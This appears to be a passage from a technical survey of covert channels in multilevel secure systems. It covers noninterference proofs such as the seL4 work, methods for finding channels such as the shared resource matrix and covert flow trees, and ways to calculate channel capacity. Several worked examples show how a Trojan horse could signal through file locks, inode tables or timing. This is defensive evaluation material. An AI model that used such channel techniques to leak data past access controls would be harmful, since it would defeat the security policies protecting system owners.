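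McCullough proposed restrictiveness, a stronger property that survives this kind of connection, so a designer can verify components separately and then combine them. It resembles the unwinding conditions, adapted to nondeterministic machines. A High input must leave the machine in a state that looks the same to Low as the state before it. Two states that look the same to Low must allow the same Low-visible events, and those events must lead to states that again look the same. But restrictiveness also considers only which events can happen, not how often they occur, so it does not solve the problem of the biased cipher.

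### Permitted routes from High to Low

A working system usually has to let some information flow from higher to lower security levels. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages for a network. Messages arrive at a "Red" side. Their bodies pass through an encryption unit, while their headers go through a bypass because the network has to read them. A "Black" side then sends everything out. Information may flow from Red to Black only through these two components. Ordinary noninterference cannot express this policy, since deleting all of Red's actions would leave Black with nothing to send.

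Some policies let information flow from Red to an encryption unit and from there to Black, but not directly from Red to Black. In *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT*, Haigh and Young (1987) developed a purge for these policies that deletes fewer actions than the standard one. It keeps an action by Red if a permitted intermediary acts afterwards. If Red sends a message, the encryption unit runs, and Red then sends another message, the purge for Black keeps the first message and deletes the second. Researchers call this intransitive noninterference because the permitted flows are not transitive.

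Rushby adopted this definition but argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was either false or applied to very few systems, because they never precisely defined one of its conditions. Rushby's replacement weakens step consistency. The analyst now has to consider only pairs of states that look the same to both Black and whoever issues the command, and show that Black cannot tell the results apart. Rushby checked the proof by machine.

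The definition controls the route information takes but not how much passes. A single action by the encryption unit keeps all of Red's earlier actions in the history. A Trojan horse on the Red side could hide data in the headers, and the system might still satisfy the policy. Rushby acknowledged that specifying what the intermediaries must do was a separate problem.

### Proofs about real systems

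An early application of noninterference was to the Secure Ada Target, a Honeywell design from the 1980s. Haigh and Young showed that an abstract model of the design satisfied noninterference for multilevel security and an intransitive version for its "type enforcement" policy, which makes access depend on the program being run. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the shared resource matrix to the design in *An Experience Using Two Covert Channel Analysis Techniques on a Real System*. The shared resource matrix method searches for covert channels using a table of which operations read or change each resource.

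The design led to LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) states that LOCK aimed to meet or exceed the A1 requirements. An abstract written during development, and repeated in *LOCK* (Saydjari, 2002), describes the top-level formal specification as complete and the noninterference proofs as just beginning. Over seven years the project became a product, the Standard Mail Guard, and Cryptosmith's *LOCK* reports that a couple of dozen systems went into military command centres. Because the proofs concerned specifications, a programmer's mistake could still open a channel in the code.

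Murray, Matichuk and colleagues closed much of this gap in *seL4* (2013). seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating system core that provides only basic services such as memory management and message passing. The team proved, with a computer checking every step, that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C enforce a form of intransitive noninterference between partitions, which are groups of programs that the kernel keeps apart. They assumed that all the programs were malicious and working together.

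Their proof compares two runs whose starting states differ only in data that Low is not permitted to learn, and shows that Low's part of the state is the same in both after any number of steps. The team established this with an unwinding condition on single steps. The property does not use a purge to hide other partitions' turns, because the kernel runs partitions in a fixed order for fixed times and every partition can already know when the others run.

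The proof establishes noninterference for a simpler specification of the kernel, then relies on an existing proof that the C code behaves as specified. This works only if the specification leaves open no choice whose outcome a program can see. Otherwise the code could base that choice on a secret and still conform to the specification. Removing such choices took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

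The work also uncovered leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. In seL4, a capability is a token that gives its holder rights over an object, and the kernel deletes an object when its last capability is deleted. The effect of deleting a capability in one partition can therefore depend on whether another partition holds one for the same object. The team prevented this by requiring the system to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, and to store that copy where no partition can delete it. They also required device drivers to check for input themselves, because the kernel's delivery of device interrupts opened another channel.

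The seL4 proof by Murray and colleagues depends on correct hardware, assembly code and start-up code, and it assumes that devices do not access memory directly. It also assumed a correct compiler, though seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that automatic checking has since removed that assumption on some processors. The largest omission is time, because the model includes timer ticks but does not measure how long operations take. The proof therefore covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels. For example, a partition could delay the next partition's turn by making a system call just before its own turn ended. Murray and colleagues thought that timing channels could not be fully excluded on ordinary modern hardware, and that at best their bandwidth could be reduced to suit the risk at each site. An accreditor would still have to decide what bit rate to tolerate,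 even with a machine-checked proof.

### Bringing time into the proof

Some recent proofs deal with timing in individual programs. In constant-time programming, secrets do not affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the program uses. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) extends such proofs to interactive programs and shows how a compiler can preserve the property. *SCHERI* (2026) proves a constant-time property for a processor design that executes some instructions speculatively, before determining whether the program needs them. These results protect a benign program from leaking by accident, but they do not confine a Trojan horse, whose author has no reason to follow constant-time rules.

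Confinement needs a guarantee from the operating system. Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, proposed that the system divide or reset the hardware state that affects speed, such as memory caches, and implemented this in seL4. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) then argued that a proof was possible if the hardware met certain conditions. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formally develops the main idea, which is to turn the timing problem into a storage problem. If High cannot influence any hardware state that affects Low's speed, Low can learn nothing about High from its clock, and the property can be proved without calculating how long each operation takes.

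Such a proof for seL4 was still unfinished in 2026. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reported that the x86 and Arm processors in Ge's tests had no way to reset some of the necessary state, so certain channels could not be closed. An experimental RISC-V processor now has the missing features.

The team planned to record which memory addresses the kernel touches, because even reading an address changes the caches. Adding this record broke many existing proofs, which had relied on nothing changing at points where the record now changed. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported that more than 685 breakages remained after the team had fixed some. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) demonstrated a proof method on a small part of the kernel and argued that it would scale to the rest. By September 2026,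 according to Sison (2026), a new approach had removed the main cause of the breakages. The team still had to verify that one-way communication between partitions leaks nothing back to the sender through timing. A multilevel system would need this guarantee before Low could safely send messages to High.

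## Methods for finding covert channels in a design or its code

The Orange Book required a thorough search for covert channels but did not prescribe a method. Gligor ruled out only arbitrary, ad hoc or undocumented searches, because evaluators had to be able to repeat the search on test cases they chose themselves. By the early 1990s developers had several systematic methods, which differ in the labour they take and the number of false alarms they produce. None can prove that every channel has been found.

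### The target of the search

Every method is a way to find a variable inside the TCB, an operation that lets High alter it, and an operation that lets Low view it. An operation here is any request a user's program can make to the TCB, such as a system call that creates a file. In the disk-quota channel, the variable is the remaining quota, which High alters and Low views by requesting disk space.

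A covert channel may need more than one altering and one viewing operation, because the two processes may need other operations to prepare for the next bit. Many operations are usually available. According to Gligor, about ten to forty can alter or view a typical covert channel variable in UNIX. A good search also records where in the code each operation alters or views the variable, because developers can later insert a delay or an audit record there.

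Analysts can search three kinds of system description for covert channels. Reference manuals exist for every finished system, but they omit the internal workings, and by the time they are written it may be too late to change the design. A top-level specification, which describes what the TCB does without giving the code, is available earlier and contains more detail. Source code contains the most detail but takes the most work to analyse.

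### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) proposed a table that analysts can build from any of these descriptions. Each row is an attribute of a resource that processes share, such as a file's size or whether it is locked, and each column is an operation. Using each operation's description, the analyst writes R for every attribute the operation reads and M for every attribute it modifies. In an English description, words such as "if" and "checks" usually indicate a read, and words such as "set" and "replace" usually indicate a modification.

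Kemmerer's example is a small file system with eight operations. Four of them are enough to show the method:

- Lock reserves a file for writing. It works only if the caller has write access, the file is unlocked and nobody has it open for reading. It then sets the file's lock flag and records the caller as the lock owner.
- Unlock clears the lock flag if the caller is the lock owner.
- Open adds the caller to the file's list of readers if the caller has read access and the file is unlocked.
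- Query tells a caller with write access whether the file is locked.

For three of the attributes, the matrix looks like this:

| Attribute | Lock | Unlock | Open | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock flag | R, M | R, M | R | R |
| Lock owner | M | R | | |
| Reader list | R | | R, M | |

The next step is to add indirect reads, which Kemmerer calls taking the transitive closure. Query directly reads only the lock flag, but Lock checks the reader list before setting that flag, so Query's result can depend on who has the file open. Whenever one operation reads an attribute that a second operation modifies, the analyst copies all the second operation's Rs into the first operation's column, repeating this until no new Rs appear. In this example, the rule adds five Rs, after which every cell in the table contains an R.

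Only an attribute with both an R and an M in its row can carry a channel, and here all three qualify. The analyst then takes each attribute that High might change, considers each operation that Low might use to detect the change, and gives the pair one of four labels:

| Attribute High changes | Lock | Unlock | Open | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock flag | P | S | L | P |
| Lock owner | N | S | L | N |
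| Reader list | P | N | N | N |

L means the two processes already have a legal channel. Changing the lock flag requires write access to the file and calling Open requires read access, so a sender and receiver with those rights could pass a message in the file. N means the receiver learns nothing useful. For example, Lock indirectly reads the lock owner, but this reveals only that whoever last unlocked the file had locked it, which is always true. S means the sender and receiver are the same process, as with Unlock, which works only for the process that locked the file.

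P marks a potential covert channel. Suppose a file has High's classification, so High may read it and Low may write to it but not read it. High opens the file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. Low tries to lock the file, which fails if High has it open. Lock does not report whether it succeeded, so Low calls Query to find out. This is essentially the file-lock leak that Fraser described to Lampson. Kemmerer notes that High and Low can send data at a high rate by using many files.

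Kemmerer gives four minimum conditions for a storage channel:

1. The sender and receiver have access to the same attribute of a shared resource.
2. The sender can make the attribute change.
3. The receiver can detect the change.
4. The two processes have some way to start communicating and to keep events in the right order. This can be another, slower channel.

The matrix helps with the first three. For the fourth, the analyst has to invent a way of using the channel, which Kemmerer says takes "imagination and insight". A lecture in UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) gives an example where the attribute is whether a file exists. The create operation modifies this attribute and also reads it, since creation fails if the file already exists. Low creates a file called "ready" at High's level. When High sees it, High creates a file called "1bit" if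 the bit is a 1, then deletes "ready" and creates "done". Low tries to create "done" and learns from the failure that High has finished. Low then tries to create "1bit", and a failure means the bit is a 1. Low then deletes "done" and creates "ready" again for the next bit.

Kemmerer's conditions for a timing channel are similar:

1. The sender and receiver have access to the same attribute of a shared resource.
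2. Both have access to a time reference, such as a clock.
3. The sender can vary how long the receiver takes to detect a change in the attribute.
4. The two processes have some way to start communicating and to keep events in order.

To illustrate timing channels, Kemmerer adds an operation called Sleep, which lets a process give up the processor early. Sleep modifies an attribute that records which process is running. The attribute is useless as a storage channel because a process that reads it can learn only that it is running. But if Low has a clock, High can use Sleep to signal Low through the processor-scheduling channel. The matrix identifies the attribute as a candidate, but the analyst has to recognize that a clock would make the channel usable.

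Kemmerer's timing conditions turned out to be too strict, so an analyst who used them to rule out candidates could have dismissed real timing channels. *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code* (He and Gligor, 1992) describes a channel in which High uses up a resource needed by the processes ahead of Low in the queue. Those processes then take longer, so Low starts late. Low never touches the resource or detects a change in it, so the channel fails Kemmerer's first and third conditions but still works. The paper also points out that only the receiver needs a clock to decode the message, and that this clock could be outside the computer. Its revised conditions are that High can alter the state of the system, the alteration can affect Low's response time, Low has a time reference, and High and Low can synchronise.

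The matrix was useful on real designs. Kemmerer had already applied it to a secure network front end. UC Davis reports that the analysts of the Secure Ada Target built their matrix by hand and found two covert channels, one using an object's assigned security level and the other its assigned type. Millen recalled that people preferred the method to its rivals because they could use it with only a summary of a system's commands, although doing so was not recommended.

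Analysts also do not have to give every internal variable a security level, a step that is a major source of false alarms in other methods. According to Gligor, however, analysts cannot prove a single operation secure on its own, so adding a new operation complicates the analysis.

### Covert flow trees

The matrix identifies attributes that might carry a channel, but not the steps for using them. *Covert flow trees* (Kemmerer and Porras, 1991) introduced a method for finding those steps. The analyst draws a tree for one attribute, with the goal of communicating through that attribute at the top, and divides the goal into smaller goals until each branch ends in an operation or a dead end. An "and" node requires all its branches to succeed, while an "or" node requires only one.

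UC Davis gives an example for the lock flag of a file. There are five operations: Lockfile, Unlockfile, Filelocked (which returns the lock flag), Openfile (which adds the caller to the reader list if the file is unlocked) and Fileopened (which returns whether the reader list contains anyone). The tree looks like this:

- Communicate through the lock flag. This requires both of the following:
  - Modify the lock flag, using either Lockfile or Unlockfile.
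  - Recognise the change, in either of two ways:
    - Directly, using Filelocked.
    - By inference from the reader list, which requires both of the following:
      - Call Openfile, which changes the reader list only if the file is unlocked.
      - Recognise the change in the reader list:
        - Directly, using Fileopened.
        - By inference from another attribute, which is a dead end.

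Combining each way of modifying the flag with each way of recognising the change gives four sequences:

1. Lockfile, then Filelocked
2. Unlockfile, then Filelocked
3. Lockfile, then Openfile, then Fileopened
4. Unlockfile, then Openfile, then Fileopened

In the two longer sequences, High locks the file to send a 0 or unlocks it to send a 1. Low tries to open the file, then calls Fileopened to see whether it succeeded. Removing Filelocked would not close this route, because Low never calls it. A matrix with its transitive closure would show that Fileopened depends on the lock flag, but the analyst would still have to work out that Low must call Openfile first. The full sequence also helps the analyst estimate the channel's rate, which depends on the operations High and Low must call for each bit.

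The tree does not show which sequences break the security policy, so the analyst still has to compare every sequence with the access rules. In Kemmerer's file system, a process needs write access to lock a file and read access to open it, so anyone who could use the longer sequences could also communicate legally through the file. The UC Davis version of Lockfile has no access check, so High can lock a file that it is not allowed to write to, and the same sequences become a covert channel.

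Trees can also contain loops, since one attribute may affect another that affects the first. The analyst therefore limits how many times a path may repeat.

### Syntactic flow analysis and its false alarms

Analysts can also trace information through the individual statements of a specification or program. In the assignment `a := b`, information flows from `b` to `a`. In `if v = k then w := b else w := c`, information also flows from `v` to `w`, because someone who sees `w` may be able to work out whether `v` equals `k`.

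In syntactic flow analysis, each variable has a security level, and a tool writes a formula for each flow stating that the destination's level dominates the source's. A theorem prover then tries to prove the formulas. If it cannot prove one, the flow may be a covert channel and someone has to investigate it. The method is called syntactic because it depends on the form of the statements and ignores the conditions under which the program runs them.

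Syntactic analysis is fairly easy to automate and works on one operation at a time, and Gligor says it misses no flow that leads to a covert channel in the text it covers. But most of the flows it flags are false. The Ina Flo tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a 20-line specification, and 116 of them were false. A different tool flagged 68 flows in Honeywell's SCOMP system, and 54 were false.

The false alarms arise because many of the variables that carry covert channels have no fixed security level. Gligor illustrates this with a simplified fragment of msgget, a system call in Secure Xenix, IBM's multilevel version of UNIX. The call can store a value from its caller in the "mode" field of a message queue, and it can return a result that depends on that field. A syntactic tool finds a path from one caller's input to another caller's output, but it cannot prove that the path is legal, because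 the level of the field depends on which processes are calling. Before msgget changes the field, it checks that the caller may write to the queue, and before it returns the result, it checks that the caller may read the queue. These checks block every illegal flow, but the tool's analysis does not include them.

The existing tools also worked mostly on formal specifications. Millen recalled that they were used only a few times, because "no real programmer liked to write formal specifications". Classes B2 and B3 did not require a formal specification, and flow analysis does not work on one written in English, so Gligor advised anyone using the method at those classes to apply it to source code.

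### Source code and semantic rules

In 1990 Tsai, Gligor and Chandersekaran published a method for analyzing source code that considers the program's meaning as well as its form. As Gligor describes it, the analyst first studies the kernel's code and data structures to find which variables a user's process can alter or view. This includes finding aliases, different names for the same piece of memory, because a change made through one name also affects the others. The analyst then traces flows to find variables that a process can view indirectly. The analyst applies the rules of the security policy last, after establishing which files or other labelled objects the flows connect and therefore which security levels apply. This order avoids most of the work of investigating false alarms.

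According to UC Davis, a process can view a variable if it can use a system call to distinguish at least two of the variable's values. The call does not have to return the variable itself. One that returns 1 when y is zero and 0 otherwise is enough. A process can alter a variable only if it can control the change, so a call that always sets the variable to the same value does not qualify. The analyst keeps only variables that processes can both view and alter, and ignores calls that only administrators can make, since administrators could leak information directly.

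Applying this method to Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years. He and Gligor later automated most of it with a tool in three parts. The first part lists the flows in each C statement. The second joins these flows into complete paths from an operation that alters a variable to one that views it. The third compares each path with the system's access rules, including checks like those in msgget. They reported that the tool found every potential storage channel in the source code and produced no false illegal flows. They were assessing their own tool on one system, but the approach does address the main cause of the false alarms.

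They also proposed extending the tool to timing channels. It would look for shared variables that High can change and that appear in the condition of an "if" statement or loop in an operation Low can call. Such a variable affects which instructions run and therefore how long Low waits. The tool would also look for operations whose running time High can control through the values it supplies. High could use these to delay the start of Low's turn, even if the two processes share no variable.

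This analysis showed that a common way of closing storage channels can leave a timing channel open. If High can fill a table and Low gets an error when it then requests an entry, the designer might suppress the error message. But the code still has to test whether the table is full, and the two outcomes may take different amounts of time. If they do, Low can get the same information by timing its request.

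Gligor used the automated tool to test how much a search based on reference manuals would miss for three variables in the Xenix file system. Analysts first built a shared resource matrix from the manuals, and Gligor compared it with the results from the Secure Xenix source code. The matrix omitted about half of the relevant operations for the variable "mode" and a third of those for the file table. Among the operations it did include, more than half of the entries lacked an R or M that was found in the source code analysis.

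This is a small test, and other manuals might do better or worse. But it shows why Gligor recommended searching the source code even for B2, where the Orange Book did not require it. A missed operation can matter even when the analyst has found the variable, because it might be the fastest way to use the channel, and the calculated rate would then be too low.

### Potential and real channels

Some flows that violate the security policy in theory are useless to an attacker. A flow is called a potential channel if the analysis cannot rule it out. It is called a real channel only if someone has found a working way to send bits through it. Gligor gives several reasons why a potential channel may not be real.

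A flow found in the code may depend on conditions that never occur. In UNIX, the read and write calls share an internal function, and each call specifies whether the function should read or write. Analyzing the function on its own reveals flows that occur only during writing. A process that calls read cannot trigger those flows, so they cannot become real channels for that call.

The operation may also change the wrong part of a variable. In Secure Xenix, a process can signal by filling the table of open files. The fork call, which creates a new process, also alters this table, but it only increases the count of processes using an existing entry, so High cannot use it to fill the table. Gligor notes that treating the count as a separate variable would have avoided this false lead.

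In other cases, whether a channel works depends on the state of the system and the values that a process supplies. The UNIX call creat uses up a file record if the named file does not exist. If the file exists, creat empties it, which frees disk space and leaves the number of file records unchanged. Low can read both the number of free file records and the amount of free disk space with the call ustat. High can therefore signal through either total, but must first make sure that the file is absent to change the number of records, or present to change the disk space.

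Analysts have to do this sorting by hand. He and Gligor explain that deciding which flows can really occur is equivalent to the halting problem (determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no general procedure can solve. The work is usually manageable, though, because potential channels are typically several orders of magnitude fewer than the flows from which the analyst extracts them. Relying on human judgement is somewhat risky, since an analyst who fails to find a way to use a channel has not shown that an attacker will fail too.

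### Why the list may be incomplete

A method can find only the channels present in the description it analyses, and every description leaves something out. Kemmerer says that the matrix increases confidence but does not guarantee that the analyst has found every channel. The matrix has no row for an attribute that nobody thinks to include. In Kemmerer's example, the English description puts no limit on the length of the reader list, but a programmer might give the list a fixed size. This would create a channel that appears only in the code, because High could fill the list and cause an error that Low can see.

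Formal specifications can also be incomplete. The developers of SCOMP compared its code with its formal specification and found that the specification left out a significant amount of the code. The omitted code included code for auditing, debugging and measuring performance, which people had considered irrelevant to security. Gligor warns that such code may still contain variables that can carry storage channels.

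Source code doesn't show how the hardware behaves, so a search of the code alone can miss channels that depend on it. He and Gligor describe a channel like Mullen's at MIT, in which Low times its reads to learn whether High has already loaded a variable into memory. Low's and High's programs contain only ordinary statements, and whether the channel exists depends on how the machine manages its memory. He and Gligor thought hardware channels were generally difficult to use, but Mullen's had worked on a machine in ordinary use.

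An analysis can also miss channels because of its assumptions. Kemmerer's method assumes a single processor that runs one process at a time, so it does not cover two processes on different processors that slow each other down through shared memory.

### Searching processors automatically

Much recent work on automatic detection deals with hardware that source-code analysis cannot cover. Many of the resulting tools look for side channels, which leak information from a program that was not written to send any. A Trojan horse can often use the same hardware effect as a covert channel by causing it deliberately.

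One approach is fuzzing, in which a tool generates large numbers of test programs and watches for unexpected behaviour. *AMuLeT* (2025) describes several examples. Covert Shotgun and ABSynthe test finished processors for covert channels that arise when programs compete for parts of the chip. Osiris discovers new side channels by generating sequences of instructions and timing them. None of these tools needs the processor's design, which manufacturers rarely publish.

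Other tools test a chip's design before manufacture, when designers can still change it. WhisperFuzz looks for timing leaks in the register-transfer level (RTL) description, a detailed description of the hardware. AMuLeT works even earlier, testing defences against speculative-execution leaks on the simulators in which designers try out new features. *DejaVuzz* (2025) tests processors by combining fuzzing with information-flow tracking, which is related to the older flow analysis of programs.

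A tool also needs a definition of a leak. Many now use a leakage contract, which states what a program's execution may reveal through the hardware. A processor violates the contract if it reveals more. Revizor searches for such violations, and *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies the approach to open-source designs before manufacture. A processor that satisfies its contract can still have covert channels, because the contract may permit some leaks.

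Fuzzing can find a leak but cannot show that none remain, because it tries only a small fraction of the possible programs. Some tools attempt a proof instead. According to AMuLeT, UPEC proves that an RTL design has no leaks caused by instructions that the processor runs speculatively and then discards, and LeaVe verifies whether a design satisfies a leakage contract. Both tools need the RTL, so an evaluator who has only the finished chip cannot use them.

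The newest tools use AI to reduce the expert labour that made the older methods expensive. *ProcReverser* (2026) uses several AI agents to investigate a processor's internal workings from the outside. The agents design experiments, adapt them to the results and analyse the data, work that would otherwise require an expert's sustained attention for each new processor. *ProcReverser* also describes SCAgent, which uses a language model to help find and verify side channels in operating systems. Agents like these might take over some of the work that Kemmerer said needed imagination, such as inventing a way to use a candidate channel. They could find more channels for the same money, but failing to find any would not prove that none exist.

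## Calculating the capacity of a covert channel

Once analysts had found a usable covert channel, the Orange Book required them to determine its maximum rate. A developer could write a test program and time it, but an attacker might write a faster one. Information theory gives a limit that no program can beat. Evaluators could calculate this limit with an exact method, which Jonathan Millen published in 1989, or with a simpler formula, which Tsai and Gligor published in 1988. Both need timings from the real machine and depend on assumptions about what the attacker does.

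### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Before a symbol arrives, Low is uncertain what it will be. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits. If X is the symbol High sends and P(x) is the probability that it is x, the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

If High sends 0s and 1s equally often, each symbol has an entropy of 1 bit. If 90% of the symbols are 0s, the entropy is only about 0.47 bits, because Low could have guessed most of them.

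Let Y be what Low observes. On a noisy channel, Low may still be unsure of X after seeing Y, and the conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains. Subtracting it from H(X) gives the mutual information, the average number of bits Low learns from each symbol:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

On a noiseless channel, the output Y leaves no uncertainty about the input X, so the mutual information equals the entropy of X. If Y is independent of X, the mutual information is zero.

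The capacity per use is the largest mutual information High can achieve by choosing how often to send each symbol. Shannon proved that suitable codes can send data at any rate below capacity with as few errors as the sender likes, and that no code can do this above capacity. The result applies to long messages, so a channel with zero capacity may still leak a short message.

Evaluators often called a covert channel's capacity its "bandwidth", which annoyed some specialists. Moskowitz and Kang (1994) pointed out in *Covert Channels* that bandwidth in communication theory is a range of frequencies. For a continuous signal of bandwidth W and power P, with noise of power N, the capacity is W log₂(1 + P/N), so it depends on signal and noise power as well as bandwidth.

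### From bits per use to bits per second

Millen gave the flip machine's capacity in bits per trial, since the rate in bits per second depends on how often Low looks. If Low looks too often, High has usually not had time to enter anything new. If Low looks very rarely, each look may yield a full bit, but the rate per second falls towards zero.

If every symbol takes the same time t, the conversion is simple: divide the capacity per use by t. Few covert channels are so regular. A request that fails may take longer than one that succeeds, and in a timing channel the difference in duration is the signal itself. The average duration of a symbol, E(T), then depends on how often High sends each one, and the capacity in bits per second is

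C = max I(X;Y) / E(T).

Capacity is the maximum of the whole fraction, bits per symbol divided by average symbol duration. Suppose a noiseless channel has two symbols, a 0 that lasts t and a 1 that lasts 2t. If High sends them equally often, each symbol carries 1 bit, the most possible, and lasts 1.5t on average, so the rate is 0.667/t bits per second. If High instead sends the 0 62% of the time, each symbol carries only 0.96 bits but lasts 1.38t on average, and the rate rises to 0.694/t. An analyst who maximized bits per symbol first and then divided by the average duration would therefore underestimate the capacity.

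### Counting messages

For noiseless channels, Shannon showed that the same answer can be found by counting the different messages High could send in a given time. Choosing one message out of N conveys log₂ N bits. If N(k) is the number of messages that last exactly k units of time, the capacity is the limit of log₂ N(k) / k as k grows.

Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, applied this to a channel with durations of t and 2t. Low sends messages up to High, which is legal, and High signals by choosing how long Low waits for each acknowledgement. Every sequence of signals begins with either a 0 or a 1. If it begins with a 0, the rest lasts k − t; if it begins with a 1, the rest lasts k − 2t. Therefore

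N(k) = N(k − t) + N(k − 2t).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. There is one message of length t, and there are two of length 2t, three of length 3t and five of length 4t (0000, 001, 010, 100 and 11). To find the long-run growth, suppose that the count is multiplied by y in each period t. Substituting this into the rule gives y² = y + 1, whose positive solution is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The capacity is therefore

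C = log₂(1.618) / t ≈ 0.69/t,

as before. If t is 10 milliseconds, High can send about 69 bits per second.

If High adds a third delay, of 3t, the equation becomes y³ = y² + y + 1 and the capacity rises to 0.88/t. Kang and Moskowitz report that as High uses more multiples of t, the capacity approaches 1/t, almost 50% above the two-delay figure. They treated 1/t as a worst case because, in practice, High cannot delay a reply indefinitely.

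### The inode-table channel in Secure Xenix

In many storage channels, the time needed to send a bit depends on the previous bit, because High may have to undo what it did last time. Millen's method accounts for this by modeling the channel as a finite-state machine. Gligor demonstrates the method on Secure Xenix, using timings from an IBM PS/2 Model 80.

The channel uses the UNIX kernel's inode table, which has limited space and holds a record, called an inode, for each file in use. High fills the last free entry by opening a file, or frees an entry by closing one. Low then tries to open a file. If this fails, the table is full and Low records a 1. If it succeeds, Low records a 0 and closes the file. Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds, whether or not the attempt succeeds, and closing one takes 0.2 milliseconds. Each bit also requires two process switches, from High to Low and back, which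 take 3 milliseconds each.

The channel has two states, full and not full, and High can send either bit from each:

| Table before | Bit | High's action | Low's action | Total with switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | None | Open fails (12) | 18 ms |
| Full | 0 | Close (0.2) | Open and close (12.2) | 18.4 ms |
| Not full | 0 | None | Open and close (12.2) | 18.2 ms |
| Not full | 1 | Open (12) | Open fails (12) | 30 ms |

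The analyst now counts messages separately for each starting state. Let F(k) be the number of messages lasting k milliseconds that start with the table full, and G(k) the number that start with it not full. The first bit decides which state comes next and how much time is left:

F(k) = F(k − 18) + G(k − 18.4)

G(k) = G(k − 18.2) + F(k − 30)

In the long run both counts grow by the same factor x each millisecond, so F(k) is roughly A·xᵏ and G(k) roughly B·xᵏ. Substituting these and cancelling A and B leaves one equation:

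(1 − x⁻¹⁸)(1 − x⁻¹⁸·²) = x⁻⁴⁸·⁴

The exponent 48.4 is the round-trip time between the two states, 18.4 + 30. The largest solution is x ≈ 1.03356. Its base-2 logarithm is 0.04763 bits per millisecond, so the capacity is 47.63 bits per second.

Tsai and Gligor's formula skips the equation. It averages the time High takes to set the variable (Tₛ) and the time Low takes to read it and prepare for the next bit (Tᵣ) over the four transitions, then adds two process switches:

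B = b / (Tᵣ + Tₛ + 2T꜀ₛ)

Here T꜀ₛ is the time for one switch, and b is the number of bits per symbol, normally 1. For the inode table, Tₛ is (0 + 0.2 + 0 + 12)/4 = 3.05 milliseconds, and Tᵣ is (12 + 12.2 + 12.2 + 12)/4 = 12.1 milliseconds. The total, including switching time, is 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or 47.28 bits per second.

The two answers are close because three of the four transitions take almost the same time. The simple formula assumes that High uses all four equally often. The best code uses the 30-millisecond transition a little less, for about 22% of bits instead of 25%, which hardly changes the rate.

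### When the simple formula is too low

The methods give different results when one symbol takes much longer to send than the other. Gligor's other example is the directory channel, in which High creates or removes a file and Low tries to delete the directory that holds it. On Secure Xenix the attempt took 3,020 milliseconds if the directory contained a file and 180 if it was empty. With the other operations included, a 1 takes 3,026 or 3,056 milliseconds and a 0 takes 446 or 468, depending on the previous bit. These four times average 1,749 milliseconds, so the simple formula gives 0.57 bits per second.

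Gligor's guide gives the capacity of this channel as 0.512 bits per second. That must be too low, because capacity is the maximum rate and an attacker could already reach the higher rate given by the simple formula. The mistake is in the last step, since the guide's solution for x, 1.00051598, gives 0.74 bits per second, about 30% more than the simple formula. High reaches this rate with a code in which only about one bit in five is a slow 1.

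Both figures lie between 0.1 and 1 bit per second, so the error doesn't change how the Orange Book's guideline applies to this channel. But it obscures a warning in the same guide that Millen's method gives higher rates when the times for 0 and 1 differ widely. Developers can create such a difference by slowing a channel only where an operation returns an error. Anyone who then recalculates the rate with the simple formula will overestimate how much the delay has reduced it. Where the two times were close, the methods' results differed by at most 20% on Secure Xenix.

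Gligor recommends Millen's method for class A1, where the Orange Book requires formal methods. Besides being more accurate than the simple formula, the method makes the analyst work out exactly what High and Low do for each bit in order to fill in the four transitions. Two people using the simple formula might make different assumptions about the preparation between bits and never notice.

### Noise and the Z-channel

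Both methods assume a noiseless channel. A database example that Costich and Moskowitz analysed in 1991, and Moskowitz and Kang later summarised, shows the effect of noise. The database keeps copies of Low's data at higher security levels. When Low wants to update an item, the database uses a two-phase commit, in which the holders of all the higher copies vote to commit or abort and a single abort vote cancels the update. A trusted program collects the votes and tells Low only the result.

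High sends a 1 by voting to abort, which always works. It sends a 0 by voting to commit, but Low receives the 0 only if everyone else votes to commit too. If there are n other voters and each aborts with probability p, a 0 arrives intact with probability

s = (1 − p)ⁿ.

Engineers call this a Z-channel, after the shape of its diagram. One symbol always arrives correctly, and the other sometimes changes into it. When Low receives a 0, it can be certain that a 0 was sent, but a 1 may have been sent as a 0.

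Suppose s is one half and High sends 0s 40% of the time. Before each vote, Low's uncertainty is H(X) = 0.971 bits. Low sees a 0 in 20% of cases, and then no uncertainty remains. In the other 80% it sees a 1, which has a one in four chance of being a spoiled 0, leaving 0.811 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.811 = 0.649 bits, so each vote conveys 0.971 − 0.649 = 0.322 bits.

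No other mix of 0s and 1s does better at this noise level. In general, the capacity of a Z-channel in bits per use is

C = log₂(1 + s(1 − s)^((1−s)/s)).

With 13 other voters, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that each voter aborts | Chance that a 0 arrives intact | Capacity per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| 1% | 88% | 0.73 bits |
| 5% | 51% | 0.33 bits |
| 10% | 25% | 0.15 bits |
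| 20% | 5% | 0.03 bits |

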